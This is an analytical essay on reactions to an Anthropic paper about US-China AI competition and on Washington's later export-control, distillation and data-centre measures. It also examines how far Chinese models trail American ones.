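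Liang and Hu also argued that advising Washington on how to contain China is "clearly outside its lane", because Anthropic is a technology company and not a think tank. As evidence, they reported that it had advertised for geopolitical analysts in March and April, at salaries of up to $295,000. One of the analysts would brief government officials on competition in AI. Liang and Hu therefore faulted Anthropic both for lacking expertise in international affairs and for hiring people who have it. Companies routinely lobby on foreign policy, and Liang and Hu did not object to Nvidia pressing Washington for the opposite policy on chips.

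A better version of this complaint is that the paper depends on claims outside Anthropic's expertise. Anthropic knows how much compute a frontier model needs, and its own records show who has been copying Claude, but it has no comparable knowledge of how quickly armies adopt new technology or how well Chinese companies use it. Ding concentrated on the paper's claims about those two subjects.

Liang and Hu mainly accused Anthropic of pursuing three commercial aims: belittling Chinese rivals, restricting them, and winning markets abroad. Whether Anthropic belittles its rivals depends on whether its claims about them are true. Chinese laboratories rely heavily on American chips, which Liang and Hu do not deny. They expressly set aside the merits of Anthropic's proposals.

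The critics are right that Anthropic would gain from restrictions on its rivals. Eastland wrote in a June Bloomberg report, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of ‘illicitly’ accessing AI models*, that cheaper Chinese imitations threatened to draw away customers as the company prepared to go public. Osmonbekov (2026) asked in Fortune, in *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO*, how well an American laboratory could defend its lead against China. Anthropic would also gain from government help with exports, but so would OpenAI and Google.

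But money doesn't explain everything Anthropic does. It gives up sales in China by keeping Claude out of the country. It campaigns against Nvidia's exports although Nvidia is investing $10 billion in the company, and it lost government business by refusing the Pentagon's terms.

In *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, an essay for the newsletter ChinaTalk, Zhang (2026) argues that political analysts in Beijing study American companies' balance sheets but often miss their leaders' convictions. At a machine-learning conference in Seoul that summer, she told a Chinese attendee that Amodei supports export controls because he prefers democracy to authoritarian rule and expects AI to make countries far more powerful. The man was baffled and asked whether there was nothing else to it. Zhang accepts that no business of Anthropic's size could run on ideology alone.

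### The claim about Anthropic's prices

Liang and Hu cite the American company Morph's comparison of 11 leading models as evidence that Anthropic is anxious about competition. AI companies charge by the token, which is a word or piece of a word. According to Science and Technology Daily, 50 million tokens from Anthropic's models cost two to three times as much as the same number from comparable OpenAI models, and dozens of times as much as from DeepSeek's.

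The article does not name the models that Morph compared. Price per token can also mislead, because a better model may finish a job in fewer attempts. Still, the general picture is credible, as Tom's Hardware reported in September that many users were moving from expensive frontier models to cheaper ones such as DeepSeek V4 Pro (*Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*).

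On these figures, price competition from China threatens OpenAI as well as Anthropic. If Anthropic's models cost at least 24 times as much as DeepSeek's and at most three times as much as OpenAI's, then OpenAI's cost at least eight times as much as DeepSeek's.

The prices also don't show why Chinese models are cheap. Anthropic says distillation gives Chinese laboratories near-frontier ability "at a fraction of the cost". If so, their low prices result partly from the practice Anthropic objects to. If the low prices come mostly from efficient engineering or thin profit margins, Anthropic is asking the government to protect it from fair competition. Liang and Hu advise the company to charge less, but doing so would not show which explanation is right.

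### Other Chinese reactions in May and June

The Chinese government does not appear to have answered the paper in those two months. MEXC's article presented a remark by Guo Jiakun as pushback, but nobody mentioned Anthropic at the press conference where he made it. According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on May 15, 2026* (2026), he was answering the Japanese broadcaster TV Asahi, which had asked whether the summit had produced any cooperation on AI. When The New York Times asked about chip controls, Guo said only that China had made its position clear before.

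Guo confirmed the planned government talks four days later in *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on May 19, 2026* (2026). His colleague Mao Ning came closer to the paper's subject in *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on June 5, 2026* (2026), saying that AI should not be "dominated by contest and rivalry", but she was answering a question about Western press coverage in general.

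Beijing cared about such accusations despite this restraint. In April, when the White House accused Chinese companies of distillation, Guo urged Washington to stop its "technological coercion", according to Xinhua's *China urges US to stop technological coercion* (2026). In May the accuser was a private company, and Beijing had just agreed to talks with Washington that a public quarrel could have disrupted.

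Chinese academics reacted more calmly than the state newspaper. Three research assistants at a centre for AI governance at Fudan University published *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) on 25 May. They summarised Anthropic's argument without questioning the company's motives, and listed Anthropic's paper among signs that pressure in the US for tighter chip controls had not eased. Another sign they listed was the MATCH Act, a bill to bring allies' controls on chipmaking equipment into line with America's. They objected to Washington's "binary logic", the idea that the US must either dominate or let China catch up.

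They also cited Stanford University's AI Index, which reported that the best American model led the best Chinese one by only 2.7% in March 2026 on Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two answers. That figure is compatible with Anthropic's estimate of a lead of several months, because a small difference in score can still take months to close.

Individual reactions are harder to trace. TraeAI, a Chinese aggregator of AI news, copied a post of 15 May in which an X user, Meng Shao, asked whether Amodei was seriously ill and complained that Trump's visit had barely begun when Anthropic started lobbying for tighter controls on China. One post is weak evidence of Chinese opinion, and no Chinese laboratory seems to have replied to the paper in public. The reaction was much stronger in September, when the state-backed Global Times called a later essay by Amodei a "Cold War playbook",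 according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026).

### Ding's seven disputed assumptions

Ding published his critique in ChinAI about two weeks after the paper came out. A former evangelical Christian, he compares Anthropic's confidence to religious dogma. He disputes seven assumptions, four in the main text and three in footnotes, and sometimes states them more strongly than Anthropic did.

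| Assumption, as Ding puts it | What Anthropic wrote |
|---|---|
| The actions that decide the competition will all fall within two years | "we have only a limited period of time" to set its conditions |
| Transformative AI will spread almost immediately | A government can field new military capabilities "in weeks, not years" |
| If its models are close, China will win on adoption | China "could secure advantages" if it adopts AI faster |
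| There are only two scenarios | They are "hypothetical" and "help illustrate" the effects of policy |
| The Chinese Communist Party would have had first access to a Chinese Mythos | The same |
| Chinese laboratories depend on distillation attacks | They "have remained close" through distillation attacks and gaps in export controls |
| A close race discourages responsible AI | It "could make" safety efforts "more difficult, and less likely" |

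### The two-year window

Ding says he has heard that AGI is two years away ever since he began working on AI governance in 2017. In January 2025 Amodei expected transformative AI in 2026 or 2027, and in May 2026 Anthropic expected it to "have arrived" by 2028. That could mean 2027, so the date has moved less than Ding suggests. But the forecast date was still about as far away in May 2026 as it had been in January 2025, and Anthropic does not explain the change.

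Anthropic denies that the competition has a finish line, yet it concludes that decisions made "this year will determine the future of transformative AI". That conclusion is plausible only if transformative AI is close. Ding thinks AI may take ten years or more to affect national power. By then China could have built its own advanced chips and reorganised its supply chains so that future controls would not reach them. Nvidia is also concerned about these long-run effects, which seem less important if transformative AI is expected soon.

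### How fast AI spreads

Ding's book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* covers more than ten technologies used across the economy, all of which spread slowly. Electricity took decades to change armies, mostly by improving communications, transport and logistics, and new weapons played little part. He adds that Anthropic's phrase "in weeks, not years" relies on a discussion of the war in Ukraine, where he thinks people have exaggerated the role of AI in drones.

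The best reply is that some uses of AI don't require an army to reorganise. A hacking unit needs little more than access to a model like Mythos Preview and people who can use it. Firefox's security fixes, for example, surged in the month the model was released. Anthropic's mistake was to put "autonomous targeting, vulnerability discovery, or swarm coordination" into one sentence. It has good evidence that vulnerability discovery can spread in weeks, but swarms also need drones, training and tactics, so Ding's history is a better guide to how they will spread.

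Ding concedes that AI could differ from earlier technologies, especially if it speeds up its own development. In response, he cites an experiment at OpenAI in which three engineers set out to build a software product without writing any code by hand. For a time they spent every Friday cleaning up bad AI output, and their main job became designing the environment in which AI agents worked. Ding concludes that a whole economy or army would need much longer to adjust in this way.

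A reader who admired Ding's book commented under the essay that he "doesn't take seriously" the possibility of massive improvement in a short time. The reader thought that, apart from one sentence, Ding had dismissed recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better ones. This is the most serious gap in Ding's critique. His example concerns how organisations adapt to AI, while the reader's objection was about how capable AI will become. The experiment also shows that a small team could reorganise its work around AI without waiting for the rest of the economy.

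Recursive self-improvement would begin at AI companies, which adopt their own tools quickly. According to Fudan University, Anthropic reported that Claude wrote over 80% of the code merged into the company's software in May 2026, up from less than 10% before early 2025. Engineers were merging about eight times as much code per quarter as in 2024. These figures come from Anthropic, and more code doesn't mean equally more progress. But electricity could not do research to improve itself, so Ding's historical cases cannot rule out a sudden jump in what AI can do. Those cases are better evidence that shops, factories and ministries would take years to make use of it.

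### Does China adopt technology faster?

Ding's evidence is strongest on adoption. In Anthropic's second scenario, China gains an advantage by making better use of slightly worse models. The main evidence Anthropic gives for this is AI+, Beijing's programme for spreading AI through the economy and government, but Beijing may not achieve the programme's goals.

Ding has written about China's "diffusion deficit", its difficulty in getting new technology widely used. Although China has very large cloud companies, such as Alibaba Cloud, its rate of cloud adoption across all businesses is half that of the US. In a forthcoming article for the journal Security Studies, he also finds that China shares technology, facilities and staff between its armed forces and industry much less efficiently than the US does.

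Cloud adoption is an imperfect guide to AI adoption, because a company that never moved its records to the cloud can still pay for a chatbot. China may also do better with machines than with office software. The Fudan researchers cite the Stanford index as placing China ahead in robotics, and they describe a growing view in Washington that China could be the first to deploy AI on a large scale. In a report on the two countries, JPMorganChase says China is betting that adoption, scale and AI in physical systems will matter more than having the best model.

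Neither Anthropic nor Ding directly compares how businesses and armies in the two countries use AI, which would be better evidence. Until someone does, Ding's figure is more informative than Beijing's plans, because the plans don't show what China has achieved. If he is right, a Chinese model that is a few months behind is less dangerous than Anthropic thinks, because China would be slower to benefit from it.

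### Are there only two futures?

Ding calls the choice between the two scenarios a false dichotomy. Anthropic gives its advice as if no other future were possible, recommending measures "to ensure we land in scenario one", though it never claims that. The most awkward omission is a future in which Washington adopts every one of these measures and Chinese models still stay only a few months behind. The tighter controls would then have lost the US sales and worsened its relations with Beijing without securing the lead. Ding writes that with unlimited time he would sketch several more likely futures, but he doesn't describe any.

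He also doubts that successful Chinese AI would entrench repression around the world. He quotes Christopher Yoo and Alex Mueller, two scholars of internet governance, who compare this fear to the old American hope that the internet would bring democracy to China, Russia and Iran. They argue that Chinese internet infrastructure would be unlikely to increase repression by governments that "have not already embraced authoritarianism".

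This objection does not address Anthropic's argument that Chinese surveillance technology already helps existing autocrats stifle dissent and that AI could free them from relying on large numbers of human enforcers. Ding agrees that AI surveillance is a serious concern.

He also objects that neither country has an AI industry that is entirely its own. The American company Perplexity lets subscribers use Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese laboratory Moonshot, and used to offer a version of DeepSeek's R1 retrained to remove censorship. Anthropic could answer that cheap Chinese models gain customers abroad in this way, as it warns in the second scenario. But Perplexity's changes to R1 show that a foreign company can use a Chinese model without accepting Beijing's censorship.

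### First access, distillation and safety

Ding concedes "some validity" to Anthropic's claim that the Chinese Communist Party would have had first access to a Chinese equivalent of Mythos Preview. Chinese regulations require some companies to report software vulnerabilities to the state, and these rules might apply to an AI laboratory whose model finds vulnerabilities. He cites a study that found the rules vague about whom they cover and cast doubt on the responsible ministry's ability to handle all the reports. It also found that Chinese researchers still help disclose vulnerabilities.

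Beijing would hardly need that regulation, however, to demand such an important model from a company under its control. Ding's better objection is that AI may help defenders as much as attackers. He points out that Mythos Preview also showed that many systems at Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, were fairly well protected. But defenders can only benefit from a model they can use. Anthropic gave American companies a head start on repairs, which a Chinese laboratory might not have done.

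Chinese officials seem to have a similar worry about the US. In August, Stan (2026) reported in *China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos* that they privately feared someone could turn the model into an offensive cyber weapon.

Ding does not dispute that Chinese laboratories depend on distillation. He cites a warning by Nathan Lambert, who writes the Interconnects newsletter, that Anthropic's broad language could hurt American AI developers. He also doubts that Anthropic, which has settled a piracy case, is the right company to complain. Lambert's warning is a good reason to draft any law narrowly, since developers distil models for many legitimate purposes. The piracy objection, which The Register also raised, concerns Anthropic's standing rather than the facts.

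Later evidence shows high demand for Claude's answers. Reuters reported that Anthropic, in a letter dated 10 June, accused operators linked to Alibaba of conducting 28.8 million exchanges with Claude through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June. That is about 640,000 exchanges a day, and the total is well above the 16 million in the February accusation against three companies. Neither total shows how much the copying helped.

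China's Commerce Ministry rejected similar American accusations in July, saying they lacked evidence and that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. CSET published a translation of the statement, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*. If the ministry is right about American companies, Washington is applying a double standard, but Chinese laboratories could still depend on distillation.

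In another footnote, Ding questions whether a large American lead would make AI safer. He quotes a theoretical study by Armstrong and colleagues of teams that race to build AI and can skimp on safety to win. When teams know only their own capability, adding more teams raises the risk at low levels of capability but lowers it at higher ones. This is a good reason not to assume that more competition is always more dangerous, but it concerns the number of teams, while Anthropic's claim is about the size of the leader's lead. The safety pledges that American companies weakened in 2026, while they were ahead, are better evidence for Ding's doubt.

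He welcomes Anthropic's support for safety talks, but his stronger objection is that tighter chip controls would undermine them, especially if governments come to rely on features built into chips to check how other countries use AI. He allows that the controls might be justified anyway, but faults Anthropic for not acknowledging the harm to cooperation. Selling more chips would not necessarily solve the problem, though. The Fudan researchers write that the American requirement to test H200s before export had already increased Chinese fears of tampering and hidden access.

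### Ding's complaint about the silence of other experts

Ding had expected more debate about a paper "with so many holes" from such a valuable company. He wrote that many people with better expertise than his either now worked for Anthropic, including several former Biden administration officials, or hoped to.

By 16 May, MEXC had carried a short quotation from Alvin Wang Graylin criticizing the paper's "arms-race framing", but Ding's point-by-point critique was unusual. Most experts may have stayed silent for a less troubling reason than Ding thinks. They had argued about chip controls for years, and Ding himself had already answered Amodei's 2025 version of the essay, so many of them may have seen little new to discuss.

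Ding's explanation is a charge about motives, like the one in Science and Technology Daily, but against other experts. Anthropic's hiring of former officials makes it plausible that some critics have gone quiet. But Ding names nobody who held back in the hope of a job, and his suspicion would be very hard to test.

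## What Washington did about the paper's requests, and how the US lead moved

When Anthropic published its paper in May, most of the measures it wanted were already in a bill or a White House memorandum. By 5 December 2026, the Commerce Department had restricted Chinese use of foreign data centres, and congressional leaders had agreed on three chip bills. The government had made a detailed public accusation of distillation but had passed no law on it. For 18 days in June, the administration applied an export policy to Anthropic's own models that was the opposite of what the company wanted for American AI.

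| Request | Before 14 May 2026 | On 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Curb chip smuggling | A House committee had approved the Chip Security Act | In the agreed defence bill, not yet law |
| Limit Chinese use of foreign data centres | The House had passed the Remote Access Security Act | Commerce Department rule in force since 19 November |
| Tighten controls on chipmaking equipment | A House committee had approved the MATCH Act | In the agreed defence bill, with a weaker clause on servicing |
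| State in law that distillation attacks are illegal | A House committee had approved a bill to list and punish offenders | No law, but an official advisory naming six companies |
| Help American laboratories share intelligence | The White House had promised to do so | Three agencies had recommended it |
| Promote exports of American AI | Already official policy | Still official policy, after the June ban on two Anthropic models |

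No official, bill or hearing appears to have cited the paper, though a search of every hearing transcript might find a mention. Officials can also use a paper's ideas without citing it, so a better test of influence is whether Washington did anything after 14 May that it was not already preparing to do.

### Three chip bills

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved all three chip bills before the paper appeared, according to American Compass, a conservative group that campaigned for them. The AI Overwatch Act, which the committee passed by 42 votes to 2 in January, would write into law the ban on selling China the most advanced chips. The Chip Security Act, which the committee passed unanimously in March, would require technology that verifies where exported chips are. The committee passed the MATCH Act by 36 votes to 8 in April.

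In July, the managers of the Senate's annual defence bill put all three into a package of amendments, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Jim Banks's office. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so attaching a measure to it is one of the safest ways to get it through. But lawmakers can drop such measures in the final negotiations. In 2025, Nvidia led a lobbying effort, with White House support, that got a similar chip measure removed from the bill, as Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.

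The scandal over Jensen Huang made a repeat much harder. Banks, a Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, cited it in November when they urged Congress to pass the AI Overwatch Act, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Hakeem Jeffries, who expected to become speaker of the House in January, promised to keep the chip provisions in the final bill. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval the three bills needed, shortly before opening a televised hearing with Huang.

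Congress still had to pass them as part of the defence bill, and Trump had to sign it. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution thought Trump would have little choice but to sign, because he wanted the bill's money for defence and the Iran war (Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026)).

Anthropic would get less from these bills than their titles suggest. Eastland reported that the AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Blackwell-level chips to China for at least 18 months, while *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) described a version with a permanent ban. Trump already opposed selling Blackwells to China, so either version would mostly stop him from reversing that policy. Neither would clearly end sales of the weaker H200. The Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for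 Chinese buyers by 11 May, three days before the paper came out.

The MATCH Act also became weaker on the servicing of chipmaking machines in China, which Anthropic had wanted to limit. Chip factories cannot keep these machines running for long without the manufacturer's spare parts and engineers. An earlier version of the bill would have stopped companies such as ASML from servicing restricted machines in China. The agreed version lets them do so with American permission. This could amount to a ban or a formality, depending on how readily the administration grants permission.

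Anthropic asked for tighter rules on smuggling and more money to enforce them. Eastland describes the Chip Security Act as a tracking requirement and mentions no new money. Nvidia and other companies had argued that tracking was untested and might not be feasible. But on 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require many overseas cloud companies to install software that can locate its chips.

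Better tracking helps only if officials act on what they find. According to Lau and colleagues, Commerce Department agents investigated Megaspeed for months on suspicion of smuggling, until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them and the case passed to the Justice Department. The Commerce Department did not add Megaspeed to its Entity List, which restricts the American technology a company can receive, until 23 November 2026, more than three weeks after the scandal broke. A larger budget would not necessarily have made the department act sooner.

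The chip bills are therefore weak evidence of the paper's influence. They had large majorities in committee before Anthropic published it, and in the autumn the scandal gave their sponsors a stronger argument than any company's policy paper could.

### The new rule on foreign data centres

Seventeen days after the paper came out, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, issued guidance on Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. According to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026), the guidance confirmed that a subsidiary in Malaysia, for example, needed the same licence for advanced chips as its parent in China. A BIS spokesperson told Quartz (2026) that the requirement dated from 2023, before the paper. The guidance did not stop Chinese companies from renting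 chips that someone else owned.

BIS addressed renting in mid-November. Its new rule requires a licence when a data centre outside the US gives Chinese companies access to more than a set amount of computing power. BIS measures this by adding up the processing performance scores of all the chips the data centre makes available to them. The limit is 12 million points, or about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Operators that already exceed it have 90 days to get a licence.

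A Chinese company might stay under the limit by renting small clusters from several unconnected operators. That might be enough to run finished models or small experiments. It would not help much with a large training run, in which thousands of chips have to work together, because the rule counts linked data centres as one. The rule also covers chips already in place, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. An operator that starts renting them to a Chinese company can need a licence long after the original sale.

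The rule's legal basis is less secure. BIS had previously advised that selling computing capacity as a service fell outside export rules, because the customer receives no hardware or software. It had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed Congress to give it power over remote access, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). BIS now maintains that renting such chips to Chinese companies has been illegal since 2023. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) expresses some disbelief at this claim. A data centre company that challenged the rule in court could quote BIS's earlier advice. The AI Overwatch Act also contains provisions on remote access, and the rule will be easier to defend if Congress passes them.

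This rule is the measure Anthropic most likely influenced. Unusually, BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed BIS to issue it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had met Dario Amodei in April, and in May he spoke of Anthropic as a partner. The rule also meets the paper's request on data centres more directly than any other measure.

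But the House had already voted for the same aim in January, and the Biden administration had tried to achieve it a year earlier. The announcement doesn't mention Anthropic, and it came days after Huang resigned in the Megaspeed scandal. Anthropic may have strengthened Bessent's view, but he had other reasons to hold it.

### Distillation before and after the paper

The distillation bill, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee by 43 votes to 0, according to The Lobby News. It would give the executive branch 180 days to identify the companies that had extracted capabilities from American models and the resellers that had supplied them with fraudulent accounts. Their names would go on a public list. Officials would then vote on whether to add them to the Entity List, and the president could choose to freeze their assets. CBO's *H.R. 8283, Deterring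 American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) put the cost at $35 million through 2031.

According to Just Security, the bill investigates and punishes companies after the fact, while Anthropic wanted a law that clearly makes distillation attacks illegal. Center for Data Innovation's *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill* (2026) argued in July that existing hacking and trade secret laws are probably not enough to stop copying on this scale, and also recommended changes to protect legitimate research. The bill was not among the three that congressional leaders agreed to put in the defence bill.

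Anthropic also wanted American laboratories to be able to share intelligence about attackers. They already shared some through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, but only to a limited extent because competitors that exchange information risk breaking antitrust law. The White House had promised in its April memorandum to help companies coordinate. Just Security's article suggested that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission jointly state that narrow sharing of this kind is lawful, as they did for cybersecurity in 2014.

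Anthropic influenced the debate over distillation before its May paper. In written testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee on 22 April, Toner (2026) cited the company's February report on the three Chinese laboratories. Six days earlier, Yusuf Mahmood had relied on a memo from OpenAI in testimony to the House committee on China. Witnesses in Congress cite AI companies when the companies supply evidence that nobody else has. In its May paper, Anthropic mostly repeated evidence that was already public, and it praised the memorandum and the committee vote as steps Washington had already taken.

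### The dispute with Alibaba

Anthropic supplied new evidence in its June letter accusing operators linked to Alibaba. The campaign it described began the day before the White House issued its memorandum and continued for six weeks afterwards. On 1 May, Tom Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, had doubted that the government's plan would frighten Chinese laboratories. If Anthropic's account is accurate, he was right about at least the first weeks.

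Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, then urged Congress to respond with "export controls on advanced American compute", according to Osmonbekov. Kevin Wolf, who used to run export controls at the Commerce Department, pointed out that existing controls do not cover distillation, because sending questions to a model is not the same as exporting it. Heck's proposal could restrict copying only indirectly, by limiting the chips needed for distillation. But Alibaba has far more chips than distillation requires, so tighter controls would probably slow its AI work in general before they stopped it from distilling.

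Representative Michael Lawler, who wrote the Remote Access Security Act and had promoted it for years, responded quickly to Anthropic's accusation. He said the Alibaba case was exactly what his bill would help prevent. The bill covers the use of controlled technology through cloud services, so applying it to distillation would probably require the government to treat a model such as Claude as controlled technology.

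### The September advisory

In September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six Chinese companies of industrial-scale distillation. The six were the three that Anthropic had accused in February, plus Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies also listed the models each company had targeted, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). They said DeepSeek had targeted Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok since late 2024, and Z.AI had taken billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by mid-2026.

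The agencies described how the companies hid their requests. Some passed them through resellers that removed identifying information, and when a provider blocked one route, the operators switched automatically to another. The agencies also said that the best-known figure in the debate, the $5.6 million that DeepSeek reportedly spent on training, left out the cost of data acquired through distillation.

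The agencies' accusation is the best support for the paper's account of distillation to appear since May, because the charge no longer came only from the companies that had lost something. The agencies went further than Anthropic, calling distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of how the six companies develop models. But judging by CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*, they seem to have inferred this largely from the scale of the campaigns. Scale alone does not show how much the copying helped, and Anthropic's figures had the same weakness.

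The agencies were more careful than Anthropic about Beijing's role, saying only that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness". In the paper, Anthropic had called the practice "systematic industrial espionage", which many readers would take to mean the state was behind it. Liu Chang, a Chinese embassy spokesman, dismissed the advisory as an attack on China's development.

The agencies recommended that AI companies quietly give worse answers to users they suspect of distilling, so that the copied material is less useful. An ordinary customer, such as a data analyst, whose legitimate requests resembled a distillation campaign would also get poor answers and have no way of knowing why. The agencies proposed telling legitimate researchers about the practice, but that helps only if the company can recognise them.

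### The ban on foreigners using Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic's request on exports required the least change from Washington, because the administration had been promoting sales of American AI abroad since its AI Action Plan of July 2025. Anthropic wanted it to continue, and to establish "trusted American infrastructure" in other countries before Chinese companies established theirs.

On the evening of 12 June, two days after the date of the Alibaba letter, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order applied both inside and outside the US, and it covered Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not check its users' nationalities in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone, according to *Trump administration lifts export bans on Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5*. The order appears to have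 been the first of its kind (Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*).

The government feared that users could bypass Fable 5's safeguards and use its hacking abilities. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had seen evidence of only one narrow method, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It added that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws without any bypass. Anthropic agreed that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but said they should do so through a transparent process set out in law.

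The two sides settled in stages. On 26 or 27 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let Anthropic release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" (Fortune (2026)). He withdrew the whole order on 30 June after a review of the risk that the models would reach adversaries, and Fable 5 returned the next day. The government had also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*.

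Anthropic's case for keeping models like Mythos Preview from China made such an order easier to justify. The Commerce Department acted on a similar fear, but its order covered all foreigners. Nothing suggests that officials took the idea from Anthropic, since Mythos Preview itself had alarmed them in April. But the episode shows that two of the company's requests conflict, because the more Washington treats frontier models as weapons to keep from China, the harder they become to sell to everyone else.

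The June order lasted only 18 days, but foreign customers learned that an American official could, without warning, switch off a model they depended on. A company in Jakarta that has downloaded a Chinese open-weight model does not face this risk. The order therefore made the cheap Chinese models that Anthropic had warned about more attractive abroad.

The November rule on data centres is similarly mixed. It requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because BIS considers the risk of diversion there high. Companies headquartered in the US are exempt if the exporter reports the sale, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). American cloud companies can therefore keep building there, while local competitors need a licence to buy advanced Nvidia chips.

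### How far behind were Chinese models in December?

Two estimates from the autumn are far below the lead of 12 to 24 months Anthropic hoped for by 2028. Sebastian Raschka, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), calculated on 3 December that the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) found a gap about twice as long in cybersecurity.

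A three-month gap means the best closed models had reached a similar level about three months earlier. Raschka used scores from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models on many kinds of tasks, so his figure describes general ability. Epoch AI looked only at skills for attacking or defending computer systems, the field in which Mythos Preview had caused alarm.

The two figures also come from different dates. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro a week after Epoch AI's estimate, so the gap in cybersecurity may have changed since. According to The Next Web, Moonshot deliberately left material on cyberattacks out of the model's training, which lowered its score on one hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Some of the remaining gap in cybersecurity may therefore be due to Moonshot's caution rather than a lack of chips.

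Both estimates compare open-weight models with closed ones, whereas Anthropic was comparing China with the US. Raschka put the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, about six months behind the closed leaders, so Amazon trailed Moonshot. Some Chinese laboratories keep their best models closed, and if one of those is better than Kimi K3.1 Pro, the national gap is shorter than three months. American laboratories have stronger unreleased models, which would make the gap longer.

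Raschka's estimate of three months and Chris McGuire's May estimate of eight may not measure the same thing, so they do not establish that China closed more than half the gap. Still, no estimate here suggests that the lead grew during 2026. Epoch AI's figure is closer to Amodei's April forecast that China would match Mythos Preview in six to 12 months than to Jack Clark's forecast of 12 to 18 months.

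All of this is consistent with the paper. Anthropic predicted a long lead only if Washington closed the routes to American chips and models, and for most of 2026 Washington had not. The rule on foreign data centres was two weeks old when Raschka made his calculation, and a laboratory takes months to train a model and prepare it for release. Chinese models were a few months behind, as Anthropic expected in its second scenario. The first fair test of its forecast will be the models that Chinese laboratories train after the new restrictions take hold, probably in the second half of 2027 at the earliest.

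### More compute or better algorithms?

Anthropic revised part of its argument on 4 December. In May it had written that most gains in AI capabilities "have historically come from simply using more" compute. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress had dominated in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that were the best in the world at the time, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and outsiders had usually overestimated the number.

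Both statements can be true, because the paper referred to a period of more than a decade and Kaplan to the last few years. But a policy for 2026 depends on what drives progress now, and the paper would have given readers the wrong impression of that.

Kaplan's figure also gives some support to Huang's claim that Anthropic trained Mythos on an amount of computing power that was easy to find in China. An H200 can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and a large training run might use 40% of that. At this rate, 10,000 of the chips, the number that ByteDance and Tencent each received in August, would take more than nine months to perform 10^26 operations. A cluster of 100,000 would take about a month, so a single training run of this size is difficult but within reach for a large Chinese company.

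But the final training run is only part of the work. Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, which is consistent with the paper. On this view, export controls hurt Chinese laboratories mainly by limiting how many ideas they can test.

A laboratory that is behind can avoid repeating the leaders' failed experiments by reading published papers, hiring people who know what worked, or studying a rival's open-weight models. It cannot get chips this way, so a lead that comes from better algorithms should be harder to keep than one that comes from more hardware.

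A compute advantage can be roughly converted into a lead in months. McGuire estimated that the compute used in leading training runs has grown about 4.2-fold a year, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated that better algorithms make each unit of compute about six times as productive every year. Together, these increase a leading laboratory's effective compute about 25-fold a year. If Chinese laboratories learned of each new algorithm as soon as American ones did, they would be about four months behind with a third as much compute, and about nine months behind with an eleventh, the ratio Anthropic cites for tighter controls.

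Both delays would be longer if training compute has grown more slowly than McGuire thought, as Kaplan's correction may imply. The delays would be about seven and 16 months if compute had not grown at all and only algorithms had improved. An elevenfold advantage in chips would then give the US a lead of between nine and 16 months, near the bottom of Anthropic's range or just below it.

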